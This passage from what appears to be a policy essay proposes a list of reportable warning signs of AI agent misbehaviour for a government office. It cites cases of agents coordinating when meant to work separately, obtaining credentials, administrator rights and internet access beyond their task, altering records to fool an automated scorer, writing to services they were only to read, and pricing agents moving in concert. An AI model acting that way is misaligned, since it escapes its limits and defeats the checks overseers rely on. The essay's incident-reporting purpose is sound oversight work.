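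Terms such as "loss of control" and "deception" are vague, and companies can reasonably complain that they don't know what to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company often can't tell whether a model deceived it until it has done the investigation that a report is supposed to start. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly notes that a bad action alone doesn't reveal why a model took it. A list of observable events, like the NTSB's, would largely avoid this problem because companies could report what the agents did before working out why.

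### A list of reportable precursors

Most of the evidence for a list of reportable signs comes from cases that ended badly or became public, so nobody knows how often the same signs lead to nothing. Collecting reports for a few years would show how often they do, and a regulator could then drop the signs that proved useless. The list also leaves out conditions such as impossible tasks, because most agents given one probably just fail. Developers should check for those conditions themselves.

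A developer could report the following events within 72 hours to one government office with the power to request records from other companies. The developer should also warn any outside organisation whose systems or credentials are involved.

- Agents that should work separately exchange messages or files. This began 59 days before the breach of Hugging Face on OpenAI's first board and two and a half days before it on the second. Agents on the German wikis did the same without any known attack, so the sign is a reason to investigate and doesn't predict harm by itself.
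- Agents obtain credentials, administrator rights or internet access that their task does not allow. OpenAI's agents had forbidden internet access by 26 May and administrator control by 26 June.
- Agents alter records that people or automated scorers use to check their work. Agents did this during the July attack to fool the scorer.
- Agents write to an outside service that their developer meant them only to read. A moderator noticed this on DseWiki on 2 June, three months before the public did. Operators and volunteers should be able to report it too, without having to show that it meets a legal definition.

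Other signs are weaker or develop more slowly, and could go into a quarterly report.

- Agents' traffic overloads a shared service. The report should state what the agents were doing, because OpenAI's repair of its server in July left the message board unexplained.
- An event recurs after staff have classed it as minor. Engineers accepted repeated O-ring damage before the *Challenger* accident. More recently, a senator's letter to OpenAI, published by Capitol Releases, quotes an employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".
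- Several competing sellers hand their pricing to agents, or their prices begin to respond to one another differently. This report should go to the competition authority. In Germany, most such changes came about a year before margins rose, but many changes in pricing software are harmless, so the authority would need to compare margins before acting.
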